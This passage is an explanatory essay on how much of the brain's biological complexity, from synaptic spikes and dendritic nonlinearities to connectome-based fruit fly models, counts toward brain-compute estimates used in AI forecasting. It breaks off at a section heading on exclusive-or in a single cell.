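# How much of the brain's biological complexity counts in compute-based AI forecasts

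## What a brain-compute estimate is and how a forecast uses it

Some AI forecasters estimate how much computation a human-level system would need, then estimate when developers will have that much. No such system exists yet to measure, so several forecasters have estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, because the brain already does everything the system would have to do.

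Estimates of the brain's compute differ widely. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, receive roughly 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If each signal counts as one operation, matching the brain takes the same number of operations per second. But one group of researchers needed a deep neural network to imitate a single nerve cell, and if every cell in the brain requires that much computation, the total is about 10^21 operations per second.

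Raising a brain-compute estimate from 10^15 to 10^21 can delay a forecast date by decades. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) calculated that a fixed sum of money bought ten times more processing power every 3.7 to 6.4 years, depending on which computers they counted. The higher estimate is larger by six factors of ten, so at those rates the forecast date would be 22 to 38 years later.

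### Cells, signals and operations

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Dendrites, which branch off the cell body, receive signals from other neurons. A single long fibre, the axon, carries signals away, and its far end splits into many terminals. A typical synapse is the junction between one of these terminals and another neuron's dendrite.

A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane by pumping ions. If incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flood in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals (neurotransmitters) that cross a tiny gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, where they slightly raise or lower the local voltage. Modellers often summarize the expected size of this change in one number, the synaptic weight,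 which changes with experience.

Nearly every estimate starts from this textbook account, which leaves out other processes in the brain. Neurons also release chemicals that spread widely, some cells share direct electrical connections, and non-neuronal cells called glia may take part in the processing too.

An adult human brain has about 8.6 x 10^10 neurons and a similar number of other cells. Estimates of the synapse count usually run from 10^14 to 10^15, or about 1,000 to 12,000 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) lists 86 billion neurons for humans but marks the number of synapses as still to be determined. A forecaster who multiplies by the synapse count therefore starts with a tenfold uncertainty, before making any decisions about biology.

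A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, that a computer performs on two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Runtime compute is the FLOP/s a system needs to run, and training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. The two can differ greatly. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. At the time, a $10,000 graphics chip performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, performed about 4 x 10^17 FLOP/s.

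Expressing the brain's work in FLOP/s assumes that a computer with enough FLOP/s could do the same jobs, not that neurons do arithmetic. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, and in practice these requirements are often harder to meet. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 ordinary processors. He had nowhere to store the synaptic weights, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so the program rebuilt the network's anatomy at every time step, and one second of simulated activity took 50 days.

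Most published figures are mechanistic estimates, which add up the compute needed to model the brain's parts. The physicist Max Tegmark, for example, multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections each and about one spike per second to get 10^15. Carlsmith found many variations on this calculation, with results from about 10^12 to 10^17, and noted that they differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. Because these estimates share a method, they would all be wrong if the method were wrong, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Functional estimates instead take the compute used by a machine that does the job of one part of the brain and scale it up to the whole brain.

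The more exotic estimates deserve suspicion. Sandberg and Bostrom list a 2006 estimate based on microtubules, protein filaments inside cells, at 10^28 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lists an estimate from the same source at 10^21 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page that reproduces Sandberg and Bostrom's list, warns that some entries "do not appear superficially credible to us".

### What is enough, what is least, and what is "equivalent"

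People who ask how much compute the brain "has" may mean several things, and conflating them causes much confusion.

Carlsmith asks how much compute would be *enough* to perform any cognitive task a human brain can. A task here is a relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour. It doesn't matter how the machine produces the outputs or whether it is conscious.

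Studying the brain yields a sufficiency estimate, an amount of compute that would do the job but may be far above the minimum. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge and wonder whether you have enough bricks. The only bridge you know of is an old brick one nearby, so you count its bricks. If it contains 100,000, you have learned that 100,000 is enough, but not how few a cleverer engineer could use.

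For some tasks, the brain might use little more compute than the minimum required. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expected that for at least a few tasks the brain uses most of its resources and comes close to the best possible efficiency. He advised Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that commissioned Carlsmith's work. If he is right, counting the brain's operations would also help estimate the minimum for those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

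People often refer to compute "equivalent" to the brain, but the phrase is hard to define. It is like asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to, which has no answer until someone says what they want to know. Carlsmith found four things people might mean. They might mean the compute needed to do the brain's tasks in any way at all, which is the minimum, and that is unknown. They might want the tasks done in a brain-like way, but then they have to say how brain-like, since each choice gives a different number. They might mean the compute at which real engineers could find such a system, which depends on how training works. Or they might mean a loose comparison with manufactured computers.

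A forecaster can use a sufficiency estimate to show that a computer has enough FLOP/s for human-level performance, but not to show that it has too few. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, then a shortage of FLOP/s does not prevent a computer that delivers 10^15 from reaching human-level performance. A computer that delivers a thousand times less might also have enough, because a better design might need only that much.

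Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the task, with less than a 10 percent chance that it requires more than 10^21. These are the personal judgements of someone trained in philosophy who spoke with more than 30 experts, and Carlsmith warned that the choice of experts may have favoured low numbers. The experts' views also depended heavily on where they placed the burden of proof. Some started from simple models that had worked reasonably well and wanted a reason to add detail, while others started from the full complexity of the cell and wanted a reason to leave anything out. Because the evidence is thin, competent people can reach very different figures depending on where they start.

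### How the figure grows with detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap shows how much depends on that choice. They studied emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a copy of it in software. For each level of biological detail, they estimated how many things the program would have to track, how many operations each would take per update, and how many updates would be needed per second, then multiplied the three numbers. They then extended hardware trends to find the first year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power.

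| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of neuron populations | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology (currents and voltages within each cell) | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome (adds concentrations of small molecules) | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 | 2201 |

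The roadmap's estimates are rough even by its own standards. Carlsmith pointed out that its method gives 10^19 for the spiking row, not the listed 10^18. The estimates rise with the level of detail partly because there are more objects to track and partly because the simulation has to update more often. Going from the metabolome to single molecules adds eighteen orders of magnitude, seven from the number of objects and eleven from the update rate, which rises from 10^4 to 10^15 per second.

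Sandberg and Bostrom framed the question of where a modeller can safely stop on this ladder as one of scale separation. The large-scale behaviour of a laser's light can be predicted without following each atom, but a turbulent fluid can't be simplified this way because small eddies keep feeding into large ones. If the brain resembles the laser at some level, a modeller can replace everything below that level with a summary. Their working assumption was that such a level exists. In an informal poll at their workshop, most participants placed it between spiking neurons and the metabolome, a range of seven orders of magnitude. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that early emulations would have to go down to protein complexes.

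Compute also trades off against understanding. Someone who knows what a brain region does can write a short program for it, while someone who doesn't has to copy the parts and let the behaviour emerge, so Sandberg and Bostrom expected the first emulations to need more detail than later ones. This tradeoff is also a reason to be careful about using their numbers in an AI forecast, because an AI system only has to do the work, without reproducing the brain's internal workings, and often those of one particular person, as an emulation must. The ladder shows how much compute copying takes at each level, and much of that compute may not be needed for a machine to write software or review a scientific paper.

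Seventeen years later, the full *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli et al.) quoted the earlier estimates as ranging from 10^15 to 10^30, leaving out the single-molecule estimate. It called hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody yet knows which details matter. Instead of making a new estimate for each level of detail, it estimated hardware requirements for two reference cases. The simpler one uses neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The richer one divides each neuron into five electrical compartments, which probably captures some of the computation in dendrites, and gives its synapses a short-term memory of recent spikes.

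For a human brain this comes to about 10^19 FLOP/s, a little above the old figure for spiking neurons and well below the one for electrophysiology. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the richer case as 1.4 x 10^19. Synapses account for 98 percent of that, so going from five compartments per neuron to a hundred would raise the total by only about 40 percent, provided the synapse models stayed the same. The post also gives a lower figure, 3 x 10^17 to 10^18, mostly because a program can skip updating a synapse until a spike arrives. That adjustment deserves less weight because it rests on an appendix which the author describes as mostly written by an AI model, although Zanichelli and colleagues also expect large savings from the same method.

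These figures do not set a new upper bound, because both reference cases omit glia, the slower chemical signals and long-term changes at synapses. An emulation built to either specification therefore could not form new memories. The 2025 report does point to memory capacity, rather than processing power, as the bottleneck. Zanichelli and colleagues noted that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips could in theory already exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. But between a leading supercomputer of 2004 and one of the mid-2020s, processing power grew about 42,400-fold and memory capacity only about 540-fold, so an estimate in FLOP/s alone can make a brain-scale simulation look closer than it is.

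### From a brain figure to a year

The classic way to turn a brain estimate into a date is to plot computer performance over time, draw a horizontal line at the level of the brain, and find when the two cross. The roboticist Hans Moravec put the line at about 10^14 calculations per second, scaled up from the retina. The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew two lines in a 2005 book. He estimated that about 10^16 signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what the brain's regions do. He put a simulation faithful enough to capture an individual personality at up to 10^19 calculations per second, because he allowed a thousand calculations per signal for interactions in the dendrites. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil expected human-level AI in the 2020s or 2030s.

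One objection is that a computer also needs software. In May 2008 the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos reached 1.7 x 10^15 FLOP/s, well above Moravec's threshold, but nobody had a program that would make it think. Moravec had answered this objection by arguing that computer power set the pace of AI at the time, and Kurzweil had devoted a chapter to software. Machine learning sharpens the objection because developers obtain the software by training, which means running the system many times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about five million games against itself to master Go. Training a human-level system may therefore require a far more powerful computer than running one.

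In a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could afford to *train* a transformative model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecast starts with how much training compute such a model would need using the algorithms of 2020, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Most of Cotra's estimates of this amount begin with the brain's FLOP/s. One multiplies it by the time a human takes to grow up. Others use it as a guide to the model's runtime compute, then work out how many adjustable parameters the model would have and how much experience it would need to learn from. Another estimate instead adds up the computation in all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted each estimate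 by how plausible it seemed, which produced a probability distribution over the training compute required. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computation would get cheaper and how much developers would be willing to spend, and calculated the probability that the training run would be affordable by any given year.

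## The case that counting signals at synapses is close to enough

Much of what goes on inside a neuron keeps the cell alive and has nothing to do with thinking. Carlsmith excludes these processes by assuming that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance of a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that took in the same signals as a neuron and sent out the same ones could do the neuron's job, even if it worked very differently inside. Carlsmith got the idea from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later head of the AI company Anthropic.

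The premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish how complicated the relation between incoming and outgoing signals is. The view that counting synaptic signals is close to enough depends on that relation taking little compute. Carlsmith argues that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers signals crossing synapses, the process that determines whether a neuron fires, and the changes that make up learning, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling add little. Including learning doesn't widen the range, because Carlsmith allots about as much compute to it as to the signals themselves.

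### The sum

Carlsmith starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Many earlier estimates assumed a rate closer to 100. Some neurons can fire that fast, but recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second, and even these rates may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire. Carlsmith gives most weight to calculations from the brain's energy supply, which put the average below one spike per second. If the true average is 10, the top of the estimated range is ten times higher.

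Multiplying the two ranges gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. The next step is to decide how many FLOP to assign to each arrival.

The lowest plausible estimate is one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse, because a program can imitate the spike by adding the synaptic weight to a running total. Artificial networks usually multiply the weight by the strength of the input first, but a spike either arrives or doesn't, so the program can skip the multiplication. The addition also doesn't need much precision. Most of the estimates Carlsmith found for the information in a synapse's strength were five bits or less, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

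A simple count of signals leaves out some of what happens at real synapses. A spike releases neurotransmitter only some of the time, though Carlsmith expects that a program could imitate this randomness with little compute. Channels in the receiving membrane also open and then close, so the conductance (how easily ions flow through) rises and falls over some milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that computing this 20-millisecond response takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's upper estimate of 100 FLOP per spike covers those 40 and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple count omits, including more elaborate uses of randomness.

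The low estimate is 10^14 synapses x 0.1 spikes per second x 1 FLOP per spike, or 10^13 FLOP/s. The high estimate is 10^15 x 1 x 100, or 10^17 FLOP/s. No measurement determines the margin between 40 and the 100 FLOPs used in the high estimate, and Carlsmith admits that his choices of "low" and "high" are not principled.

A simulation also has to calculate when each neuron fires, which may take roughly as much compute as processing the signals at synapses. The brain has at least a thousand times more synapses than neurons, but a typical synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds, while a program may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second to see whether it has reached its threshold.

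| Model of the firing decision | FLOP per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, as in artificial networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, single compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |

The threshold unit outputs nothing until its summed input passches a certain level. The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses differential equations to track the ion currents through the membrane, and its single-compartment form treats the whole cell as having one voltage. Izhikevich's model replaces these equations with two short ones. Izhikevich argued that this loses almost nothing, because a change of coordinates turns a class of Hodgkin-Huxley models into his. Carlsmith treats Izhikevich's model as a reasonable default and thinks Hodgkin-Huxley is probably more detailed than necessary. The FLOP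 counts for both models come from Izhikevich, and Carlsmith did not check them.

These compute estimates could also be too high. Paul Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then compute all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar went further and counted a firing decision only when the neuron fired.

### What branches add

Every model in the table leaves out the shape of the cell. A point neuron adds up its inputs as if each synapse sat directly on the cell body. But real dendrites have voltage-sensitive channels of their own, so inputs that arrive close together on one branch can produce a larger response than the sum of their separate effects, which is one kind of dendritic nonlinearity. A branch can also produce its own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites had five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies.

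Amodei offered a general reason to think that dendritic nonlinearities add little compute. Many of them amount to summing some of the cell's inputs and passing the total through a simple curve. Dendrites branch like a tree, so each input feeds into one branch, and each branch feeds into the next until they reach the cell body. A tree like this can't have more junctions than inputs.

Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinearity. A point neuron makes 1,000 additions and applies one nonlinearity, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten dendritic subunits, each subunit adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinearity, which takes 110 FLOP, or 1,100 for all ten. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final nonlinearity, which takes another 20 FLOP and brings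 the total to 1,120, only 11 percent more than the point neuron. Carlsmith estimates that even having as many subunits as inputs would increase the total only about elevenfold.

Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found this kind of argument persuasive, though the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not. The argument also assumes that each nonlinearity takes little computation and that branches don't interact much. Spikes that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites complicate these assumptions. If every subunit could receive every input, as units in many artificial networks do, the reduction in computation would disappear.

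A more serious weakness is how the example counts operations. It counts 1,000 additions for the point neuron at every update, whether or not any spikes have arrived, so the operations for ten subunits look few by comparison. Carlsmith's synapse estimate, however, counts operations only when spikes arrive. A thousand inputs that each receive one spike per second together receive about one spike per millisecond, so the additions take 1 FLOP per millisecond instead of 1,000. If the program still has to update the subunits every millisecond, they now account for most of the computation. Carlsmith concedes that 100 or 1,000 dendritic nonlinearities per neuron could easily multiply the estimate by 100 or 1,000.

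Even so, the dendritic tree limits how much compute its nonlinearities can add. At 10 FLOP per nonlinearity and a thousand updates a second, ten subunits in each of 10^11 neurons would require 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and a hundred would require 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range. One nonlinearity for every synapse, the most the tree allows, would require 10^18 to 10^19. Dendritic nonlinearities could therefore push the total past 10^17 FLOP/s, but not near 10^21 unless each one took far more computation than a simple curve or needed updating far more often than once a millisecond.

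### Spikes or timesteps

The same choice arises for synapses. A program that uses 1 FLOP per synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, needs 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s before any allowance for complications. Both this figure and Carlsmith's assume the same biology, but this one is a thousand to ten thousand times higher because Carlsmith counts 1 FLOP only when a spike arrives.

Counting computation per spike makes sense if nothing at a synapse needs computing between spikes. On the simplest account, a synapse's weight doesn't change until the next spike arrives. Its conductance does fade between spikes, but if it fades at the same rate at all of a neuron's synapses, a program can keep one fading total for the neuron instead of tracking each synapse separately. Simulations already use this kind of shortcut. In a large cortical simulation from 2009, IBM researchers updated every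 neuron at every time step but updated a synapse only when a spike reached it.

Other modellers update everything at every step, and much of the computation on ordinary AI hardware is multiplication by zero. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than a fact about the brain. That seems right for signals that only need to be added up, but it is less clear for learning, because some quantities inside a synapse may keep changing between spikes.

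The compute needed also depends on the length of the simulation's time step. A simulation that updates at every step would need a thousand times as much compute with one-microsecond steps as with one-millisecond steps. Neurons in an owl's auditory system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds in the timing of sounds, and under some conditions even simulations of simple neurons need one-microsecond steps to get the network's behaviour right. But the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith has built networks of simple spiking neurons that recognise numbers and predict sequences of them, and he typically uses one-millisecond steps.

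### Do simple units predict real neurons?

The sum shows how much compute simple model neurons would need, but not whether they are good enough. One way to test this is to measure how well they predict what real neurons do.

In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues tried to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, with simpler models. A one-layer model, in effect a point neuron, explained 82 percent of the variation. Adding a layer of dendritic subunits raised this to 94 percent. Simple models have also predicted much of the spiking of real cells in a dish, but in many of those experiments the researchers injected current into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. Nobody knows how closely the detailed simulations match real neurons.

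Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, used recordings from whole populations of neurons instead. For each neuron, Lynn measured how its firing depended on each of the others individually, then built the most random model consistent with those measurements, without adding any information about combinations of inputs. Mathematically, this model is a standard artificial neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an S-shaped curve. In a recording of 1,485 neurons from a mouse hippocampus, the models explained over 90 percent of the variability of a typical neuron. They did about as well in more than 10,000 neurons from mouse visual cortex. In the hippocampus, they also predicted all but 0.15 percent of the correlations among groups of three neurons, although Lynn had not fitted them to any of those correlations.

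This is strong support for simple units, but the "inputs" in these models are whichever recorded neurons best predict the cell's activity, whether or not they are connected to it. If two cells receive the same signal, one cell's activity will predict the other's well, but we learn little from that about how either cell processed the signal. The roundworm *C. elegans* offers a fairer test because researchers can record from almost its whole brain, so the data include nearly all of a cell's real inputs. In the worm, the models explained 62 percent.

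Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, argues that a coarse measurement can make a complicated cell look simple. His example is an imaginary neuron with six inputs on two branches, each of which responds only if all three of its inputs are active at once. A model that treats the six inputs separately captures 55 percent of their predictive information. When an observer sees only a single summary variable at the cell body, the same kind of model captures 98.9 percent of the predictive information that remains, because the summary discards most of the interactions. Lynn's percentages don't have exactly this problem, since they measure how much of the neuron's entire variability the model explains. But they describe relations between the outputs of cells, and Dehghani is right that such relations don't show what the dendrites did to produce them.

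### Fly brains built from simple units

The best evidence that simple model neurons can reproduce much of what a brain does comes from the fruit fly. Researchers have mapped its connectome, the full wiring diagram of its neurons and synapses, so they can build models with the real connections but crude neurons.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain as leaky integrate-and-fire units, which add up their inputs, slowly lose charge, and spike when their voltage reaches a threshold. Izhikevich had advised against ever using such units, arguing that they can't reproduce even the basic behaviour of cortical neurons. The fly model gives every neuron the same properties and ignores its shape. As in Carlsmith's 1-FLOP account, an arriving spike adds a weight to the receiving neuron's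 running total. The weight depends on how many synapses connect the two cells. Izhikevich puts each unit at 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond, so updating all the neurons would take about 10^9 FLOP/s, far less than a single graphics chip delivers.

The fly brain model has one free parameter, the strength of a single synapse. The rest comes from the connectome, predictions of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases, and earlier fly studies. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, or feeding tube, also fired. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs after they shuffled the connection strengths.

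The researchers then tested the model against real flies. For each of 106 types of neuron, they used the model to predict whether activating that type alone would make a fly extend its proboscis, and used light to activate the same cells in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger the response, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, 4 did. The model also made a bolder prediction about a group of taste neurons that earlier research had linked to attraction to low salt. It predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction.

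Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 percent agreed with experiment. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because most of the 106 cell types screened have no effect on the proboscis, which is easy to predict. Excluding that screen, accuracy was 84 percent.

The model failed for some neuron types. One type that makes flies extend the proboscis seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but every neuron in the model is silent until something drives it, so there was nothing to inhibit. Another type probably relies on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues therefore expect poor results wherever background inhibition or chemical signalling is important. They also think modelling each neuron's shape might improve accuracy, but their explanations for the clearest failures did not involve dendrites.

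Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modeled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Most of the model's neurons are single compartments that don't spike, and it has 734 free parameters for about 1.5 million connections. They trained it to detect motion in video, using no recordings of neural activity, then checked whether its neurons behaved like the fly's.

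Researchers had already established whether 32 of the fly's cell types respond to light getting brighter or getting darker, and the ten best of the 50 trained models, taken together, got all 32 right. They also correctly predicted which cells are the fly's best-known motion detectors, and that the cells feeding them have no preference for direction. However, some of the 50 models did the task almost equally well with a key cell type tuned to the opposite direction. This difference matters less for estimating how much compute the task needs than for explaining the fly, because both versions use neurons that take equally little compute to simulate.

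Lappalainen and colleagues justified modeling neurons as single compartments partly by the small size of many neurons in this part of the fly's brain. They made an exception for one cell type, which is among the largest in the fly's brain and has distant parts that are electrically isolated from each other. They gave it a separate compartment for each column it passes through. Pyramidal neurons in the human cortex have long, heavily branched dendrites with thousands of synapses, so the single compartment that works for most fly neurons may not work for them.

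Wiring seems to have mattered more than biological detail in these models. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to simulate the fly's brain, made before the connectome was complete. Both teams modeled about 15 percent of the brain's neurons and guessed many of the connections. One team used integrate-and-fire neurons and the other used detailed Hodgkin-Huxley models, but neither could predict the activity of particular neurons well.

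Later teams have extended Shiu's model. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026), Asis, an independent researcher, let one set of synapses weaken when dopamine arrived together with an odour. After 30 pairings with a simulated punishment, the response of the neurons that draw the fly towards the odour fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second, while their response to other odours changed little. The model then learned to avoid a second odour without forgetting the first.

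To get that far, Asis had to repair the model by hand. In a real fly, some of the neurons that process smell are linked by direct electrical connections, which the model lacks. With only chemical synapses, these neurons responded to every odour in nearly the same way. Asis reversed the sign of 44 neurons' outputs to stop this, then made another set of connections eight times stronger because too few cells were responding. The altered model fully reproduced 8 of Shiu's 13 benchmark results, partly reproduced 3 and failed to reproduce 2. The repairs added almost no compute, but they were needed because simple units didn't produce the right behaviour from the wiring alone, and Asis knew what to fix because researchers already understand a good deal about how flies smell.

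Two other papers from October 2026 also build networks from the fly's wiring. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) applies Shiu's equations and parameters, without retuning them, to a connectome that includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) gives each connection one adjustable number and trains the network on tasks such as adding 38 and 45. This second result is about what a network with a fly's wiring can learn, so it isn't evidence about how real fly neurons work.

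### The circuits that were easy to check

These successes may give a misleading picture of the brain as a whole. If simple models work for some circuits and fail for others, researchers will publish the successes, and the remaining circuits may be unsolved because simple models can't capture them. The fly results are open to this objection. Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming because both have well-understood inputs and outputs and many earlier experiments to compare against. Both are also short reactions to a stimulus, very different from writing software or reviewing a scientific paper.

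The worm *C. elegans* is the usual counterexample. It has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of the worm's behaviour.

Carlsmith's partial answer is that researchers may have done best with the senses and movement because they can identify and control the inputs and outputs there, not because the neurons are simpler than those deep in the cortex. Simulating the worm's 302 neurons is hard because people don't yet know what to put in the model, clearly not because they lack FLOP/s. Whatever is missing might need a lot of compute, or it might just be the right numbers for equations that need little, as it was for Asis.

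Artificial neural networks also support this view. They perform very complex tasks with units that only sum their inputs and apply a simple nonlinear function, and engineers can often swap one function for another without much effect. This shows that very simple units are useful for building intelligent systems, though not that biological neurons are equally simple. Carlsmith notes that no model with more biological detail has had comparable practical success.

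### How confident Carlsmith was, and who was asked

This range underlies Carlsmith's view that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. He also puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent, which still allows for a requirement far above the range. He considers dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute firing decisions take, and the deep network that David Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 implies a figure of 10^21.

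Neuroscientists don't agree on which neuron models are good enough. Anthony Zador told Carlsmith that integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, are adequate. Larson thought very simplified models were unlikely to be good enough. Eric Jonas said that active dendrites could conceivably require anywhere from ten to 100,000 times more compute than a simple sum of inputs. Carlsmith's impression was that a substantial fraction, perhaps a majority, of computational neuroscientists with a view would consider even single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models more detailed than necessary. But many experts admitted that such opinions, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, the tradition a researcher trained in, or a wish for one's own research to be important.

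Carlsmith warns that the way the experts were chosen may have favoured low numbers. They had relevant expertise and were willing to talk about the subject. Other interviewees recommended some of them, and some had links, occasionally indirect, to the professional and social circles around Open Philanthropy. A scientist who considers the question premature has less reason to accept an interview about it, so the apparent majority for simple models may partly reflect who agreed to talk.

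## The case that a single neuron computes as much as a deep network

The argument that dendrites add little compute assumes that each nonlinearity takes only a few operations and that signals flow mostly one way, from the branches to the cell body. Research on dendrites casts some doubt on both assumptions. The figure of 10^21 FLOP/s comes from a test in which three neuroscientists trained an artificial network to imitate a single neuron.

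### How a dendrite does more than add

A point neuron treats every signal as a fixed amount to add to a total. In a real dendrite, a signal's effect depends on what nearby synapses are doing, even where the membrane has no voltage-sensitive channels. An excitatory synapse opens channels that let positive ions in. The current through them is proportional to the gap between the local voltage and the voltage at which the flow would stop, around 0 millivolts. The inside of a resting cell is at about -70 millivolts. If a neighbouring synapse has already raised the branch to -35, the gap is half as wide and the next input brings in half as much current. Two inputs on the same branch therefore affect the cell body less than two inputs on separate branches. Inhibitory synapses open channels that let excitatory current leak away before it reaches the cell body, so they scale down nearby excitation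 instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

NMDA receptors make neighbouring inputs reinforce one another. Most excitatory synapses also have AMPA receptors, which open whatever the voltage and close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors can pass current for tens of milliseconds, but magnesium ions plug most of their channels at the resting voltage. When other inputs raise the local voltage, some of the magnesium comes out, more current flows in, and the voltage rises further, which unplugs more channels. If enough inputs arrive close together, this feedback produces an NMDA spike, a large, long-lasting rise in the voltage of one branch.

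Modellers often describe the plugging with a formula that Jahr and Stevens published in 1990. At a typical concentration of magnesium, the fraction of open NMDA channels that can pass current at voltage V is

1 / (1 + 0.28 e^(-γV))

where γ sets how steeply the fraction rises. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, set γ to 0.08 per millivolt. The fraction is then about 1 percent at -70 millivolts and 24 percent at -30. The gap that drives the current shrinks from 70 to 30 over the same range, but the current still grows about eightfold.

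The large pyramidal cells in the fifth of the cortex's six layers can also produce calcium spikes. Each has a thick apical dendrite that runs from the cell body towards the surface of the cortex, where it branches into a tuft. Just below the tuft is a zone with many calcium channels. Strong input opens these channels, which raises the voltage for tens of milliseconds and can make the cell fire several spikes in a row.

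Spikes also travel backwards, from the cell body into the dendrites. If one reaches the calcium zone just as input arrives at the tuft, the two together can trigger a calcium spike that neither would trigger alone. As a result, the cell fires a burst when its top and bottom receive input at about the same time.

These backward-travelling spikes break the one-way flow assumed in the argument that dendrites take little compute to simulate. The voltage in each branch depends on whether the cell body has just fired, and so on the input to every other branch. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) found that in living mice the spikes take about 4 milliseconds to travel 280 micrometres and lose nearly two-thirds of their height every 211 micrometres. How far they spread also depends on how the cell has fired recently. A program would have to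 send one extra signal to every branch each time the cell fires, which takes little compute at one spike per second. It might also have to track how well each branch can carry the signal at that moment.

### Exclusive-or in a single cell

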